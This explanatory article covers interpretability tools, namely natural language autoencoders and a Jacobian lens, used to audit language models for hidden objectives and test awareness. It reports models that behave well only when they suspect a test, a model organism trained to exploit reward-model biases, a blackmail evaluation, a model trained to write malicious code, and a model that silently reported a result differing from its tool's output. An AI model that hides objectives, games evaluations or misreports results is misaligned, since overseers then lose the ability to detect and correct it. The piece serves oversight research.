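A model has no reason to hide a planned rhyme, but it may have learned to hide an unwanted objective by denying it or behaving well during tests. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a problem of this kind in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers steered it away from representing its situation as a test, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda and colleagues add that it is hard to verify that such a change comes from reduced test awareness rather than a side effect of the steering.

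### Translating activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that doesn't require the researcher to guess the objective first. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from this description alone.

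Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation accurately. If the activation represents a coming rabbit, a description that mentions a rabbit should help. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where *h* is the activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

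Untrained verbalisers write nonsense because they have never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and describe what a language model might be thinking about as it predicted the next words. They trained both halves of the NLA on these guesses, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and then used reinforcement learning to raise it to 0.6–0.8.

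The second stage needs no labels, whereas activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks an oracle whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle may guess yes. An NLA gets no such hint, so an unexpected mention of Russian is more informative.

### Changing the rabbit to a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, which ended it with a starving rabbit, as Haiku had. The NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit repeatedly, but it also included invented details, such as a heading that read "Foolish poetry!"

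To test whether the model used this information, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", then passed both versions through the reconstructor. If *d* is the edited reconstruction minus the original one, the new activation is

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × d/‖d‖

where *α* sets the strength of the change. Anything that the two descriptions share, including the invented heading, should largely cancel out in *d*.

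The researchers changed the activation only at the line break. When *α* was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" no longer appeared at the end of the line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the method succeeded only about half the time, and some outputs were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Claude 3.5 Haiku write "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The Opus NLA may therefore have read a layer where the planned word has less influence.

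Because the intervention came several words before the ending, this is evidence of forward planning in Opus 4.6. However, "mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the experiment shows that the model can follow an inserted target, as Haiku did when it ended lines on "green". The couplet had also been public since 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have remembered "rabbit" from its training data. A new couplet would better test whether the model chooses a word for itself.

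An edit containing "mouse" might also make that word more likely everywhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment closer to the search for an objective. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

The NLA's descriptions did mention it. The researchers edited the descriptions at the end of the formula so that even numbers led to a penalty, then added the resulting vector at that token alone. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. Since the edit changed only the reward, it seems to have altered information that the model used to choose a number. But the original behaviour was fragile. It depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through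 Anthropic's public interface.

### Finding the aim behind a habit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave an NLA to an automated investigator based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The investigator examined a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had the reward-model objective. Its report counted as a success only if it went beyond identifying habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and established that the model knew these habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

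In earlier work at Anthropic, sparse autoencoders helped investigators solve this task only if the autoencoders' training data included the documents about reward-model biases. An autoencoder trained on those documents may mainly be a way to search them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their NLA and a new sparse autoencoder on general text only.

Investigators with the NLA could identify the objective without searching the model's training data. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the activations throughout the response, and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. It did not reliably improve the success rate.

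Investigators with all the training data also did better with the NLA. But those who could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fictional study, often found the study almost immediately, and the NLA did not help them. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of habits that investigators found.

The choice of layer makes the result less impressive. The researchers applied the NLA to a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had already found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, as in their main experiments, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know which layer to use might well have missed the objective.

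The verbaliser could also have supplied some of the answer itself. It started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned about the fictional study too, and might mention it in response to a weak hint. Running the same verbaliser on activations from an ordinary version of Claude 3.5 Haiku would show how often this happens.

### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested (evaluation awareness). In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him. In one run, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

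Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should raise or lower its suspicion that it was being tested, and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed accordingly. They read activations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test or benchmark. Another language model judged the descriptions and agreed with human judgements in 97 per cent of 186 cases.

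| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests instead of real use | More awareness | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests; 4% in internal coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from awareness | More or less awareness | As expected on all six tests |
| More realistic prompts | Less awareness | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, with several differences within the noise |

The comparison with real use is essential because a few false alarms can have a large effect on this measure. If each description had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly mentioning a test, the share of responses that counted as aware would be

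1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

In the coding sessions, two of 50 responses counted as aware, both from conversations about designing tests. The NLA therefore seems to produce few false alarms of this kind.

On seven of the ten tests above 5 per cent, the model never mentioned its suspicion in writing. On the blackmail test, however, the written reasoning showed more awareness than the NLA's descriptions did. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens usually missed the passage where the model mentioned a test. Even tokens next to that passage showed no sign of awareness.

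These checks support the claim that the NLA detects information about testing, but that information may not amount to a belief. For example, the judge counted a description that called a question "GPQA-style", after a science benchmark. A model might recognise a benchmark's format without concluding that anyone is observing it. Making the prompt more realistic also changes the format, so that check has the same problem. The steering check avoids it, but mainly shows that the NLA can read a direction that researchers have added.

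None of the three checks shows that the suspicion changed what Opus 4.6 did. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 tested for such an effect, and the increase in misaligned behaviour suggests that awareness of testing can hide a problem.

### Accurate reconstructions from false statements

An NLA is trained to reconstruct activations and is not directly rewarded for true statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that many of the NLAs' statements about the input were false. About 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28 per cent of its claims about names and other entities and 24 per cent of its claims about details.

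An experiment on a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, shows how far reconstruction and truth can diverge. Outside researchers trained one NLA in the usual way. For a second, they told Claude to write false guesses about each text in the first stage of training. They then trained both NLAs with reinforcement learning and had Claude judge their statements about new texts.

| Measure | Ordinary start | Implausible start |
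|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, although 99.3 per cent of its statements remained implausible. Reinforcement learning also improved the ordinary NLA's reconstructions while making its statements less accurate. A high FVE therefore doesn't guarantee that a description's claims are true.

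A false statement can still carry useful information. For a text about exercise equipment, the NLA with the false start described a book about exercise. There was no book, but the description still gave a reconstructor the correct topic. Even when Claude wrote false guesses, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose first stage used only the part of each guess that described the last word reached an FVE of 0.67, so that part may account for most of the score.

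This also limits what the original paper's test for hidden codes can show. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to depend on their ordinary meaning and not on a code in the wording. But a false claim about a book on exercise would still suggest exercise in French, so the test doesn't show that the descriptions are true.

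The experiment used a small model and much less data than Anthropic's own tests, so its error rates don't apply to Opus 4.6. Its judge also compared the statements with the text, not with the model's computation. A false claim that a book is present doesn't prove that a claim about the model's suspicion is also false, but it does mean that investigators need evidence for the claim about suspicion.

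The descriptions themselves can provide some of the evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they appeared at several nearby tokens, and that removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. Both patterns were too weak to determine whether an individual claim was true. Intervention and independent methods provide better checks.

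An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five conversations, the NLA's descriptions named the language the model would use well before it wrote any of it, and rarely named others. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found training data with this fault. The data existed independently of the NLA, so finding it is much stronger evidence than a plausible description.

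In another case, a calculation tool returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A trace through the network's features confirmed that those for numbers ending in 91 were active early and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. References to deception appeared only when the model wrote its answer, and the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive the user.

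### Reading words a model is disposed to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces Anthropic's Jacobian lens as a refinement of the logit lens. It estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the words the model writes at the current position and later ones. The lens doesn't write explanations, so it can't invent a heading or a book.

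For each layer, the researchers averaged these effects over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, for all t′ ≥ t

Here *h_t* is the activation at position *t*, and *h_final,t′* is the last layer's activation at that position or a later one. The matrix *J* converts a middle-layer activation into its average effect on the last layer. The lens then applies the model's own unembedding matrix *U*:

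p = softmax(U norm(Jh))

The logit lens uses the same formula without *J*. Averaging over many texts is meant to find words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, even if the current text never calls for them.

In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the count, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". "Halfway" appeared in neither the prompt nor the output, so a simple search for repeated or predicted words would have missed it.

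Silent reasoning tasks can test whether a model uses what the lens finds. Suppose a model has to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, without writing out any reasoning. It may represent "spider" before it answers "eight", although neither the question nor the answer contains that word. The researchers intervene by measuring an activation along the lens vectors for two words and swapping the two values, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If swapping "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "six", this would be good evidence that the model had used the intermediate word.

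The paper reports that when researchers suppressed the representations that the lens identifies, models could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but they struggled with more complex reasoning they had to do internally. This supports the idea that these representations do more than prepare words for output, although suppressing many of them gives less specific evidence than swapping one concept for another.

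The lens's readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they mainly show the next token. The basic lens also has only one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so an idea that needs several tokens may not show up clearly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations and discards groups with noisy results. In preliminary tests, this version found intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

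### Using the lens in audits

A single word can suggest where an auditor should look. In a model with the reward-model objective, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In another model, trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". The researchers knew what both models had learned, so they could recognise the relevant words. An auditor without that knowledge might misread "trick", which could also appear when a model is solving a riddle or reading about magic.

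In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" even when the model did not say it suspected a test. When the researchers removed the corresponding representations, some models behaved maliciously where they had previously behaved well. This is evidence that the models used those representations, and the NLA study of Opus 4.6 lacks such evidence. But removing the idea that a scenario is fictional might also change how the model understands it, so the result needs the same caution as the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5.

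The researchers also used the connection between what a model might say and how it reasons silently to change its behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and the lens then showed words such as "honest" and "integrity". Removing those representations largely reversed the improvement. These words described a tendency that affected behaviour in several situations, which is closer to an objective than a planned rhyme is.

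In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) combined lens readings with other information about individual neurons. They compared models before and after training that implanted unwanted behaviour, and found that the changed neurons could help an auditor discover that behaviour. This method requires an earlier version of the model, which a developer usually has but an outside auditor may not. Its success may also depend partly on the unusually clear traces that narrow training leaves.

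### How laboratories judge progress

FVE has much the same weakness as the measures that once guided research on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind. Nanda and colleagues there spent much of 2024 on these autoencoders, judging each one by how accurately it reconstructed activations from a small number of features. Looking back, they felt they had learned little from better scores about what the autoencoders could do.

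The team learned more from specific tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from a few features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were still useful for finding things researchers had not thought to look for, including implicit planning. The team reduced its work on them because simpler methods often did better when the researchers already knew what they wanted to study.

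Nanda and colleagues now recommend proxy tasks, which give measurable feedback on today's models and stand in for a problem that matters in future ones. One of their examples is discovering a model organism's hidden goal. They advise researchers to try simple methods such as prompting and steering first, and to ask whether success would make them more confident about the larger problem. A couplet can show that a tool detects a word before the model writes it, but an auditing game is closer to the problem of concealed objectives.

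Even a good proxy can mislead if researchers optimise for it too heavily. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Similarly, an NLA could work well on model organisms with a documented objective but be unable to describe one that arose during ordinary training.

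Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team also now concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

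Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitoring, which inspects activations directly. The team also investigates misbehaviour after it has happened, including cyber exploits against real people and systems. These investigations often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its written reasoning may not show.

The amount of text that the full NLA method generates is another obstacle. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every position in a 10,000-token conversation would produce about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for anything much longer. Developers who use NLAs on long conversations therefore have to choose which tokens to read. In the blackmail test, a random sample missed suspicions that the model had stated openly.
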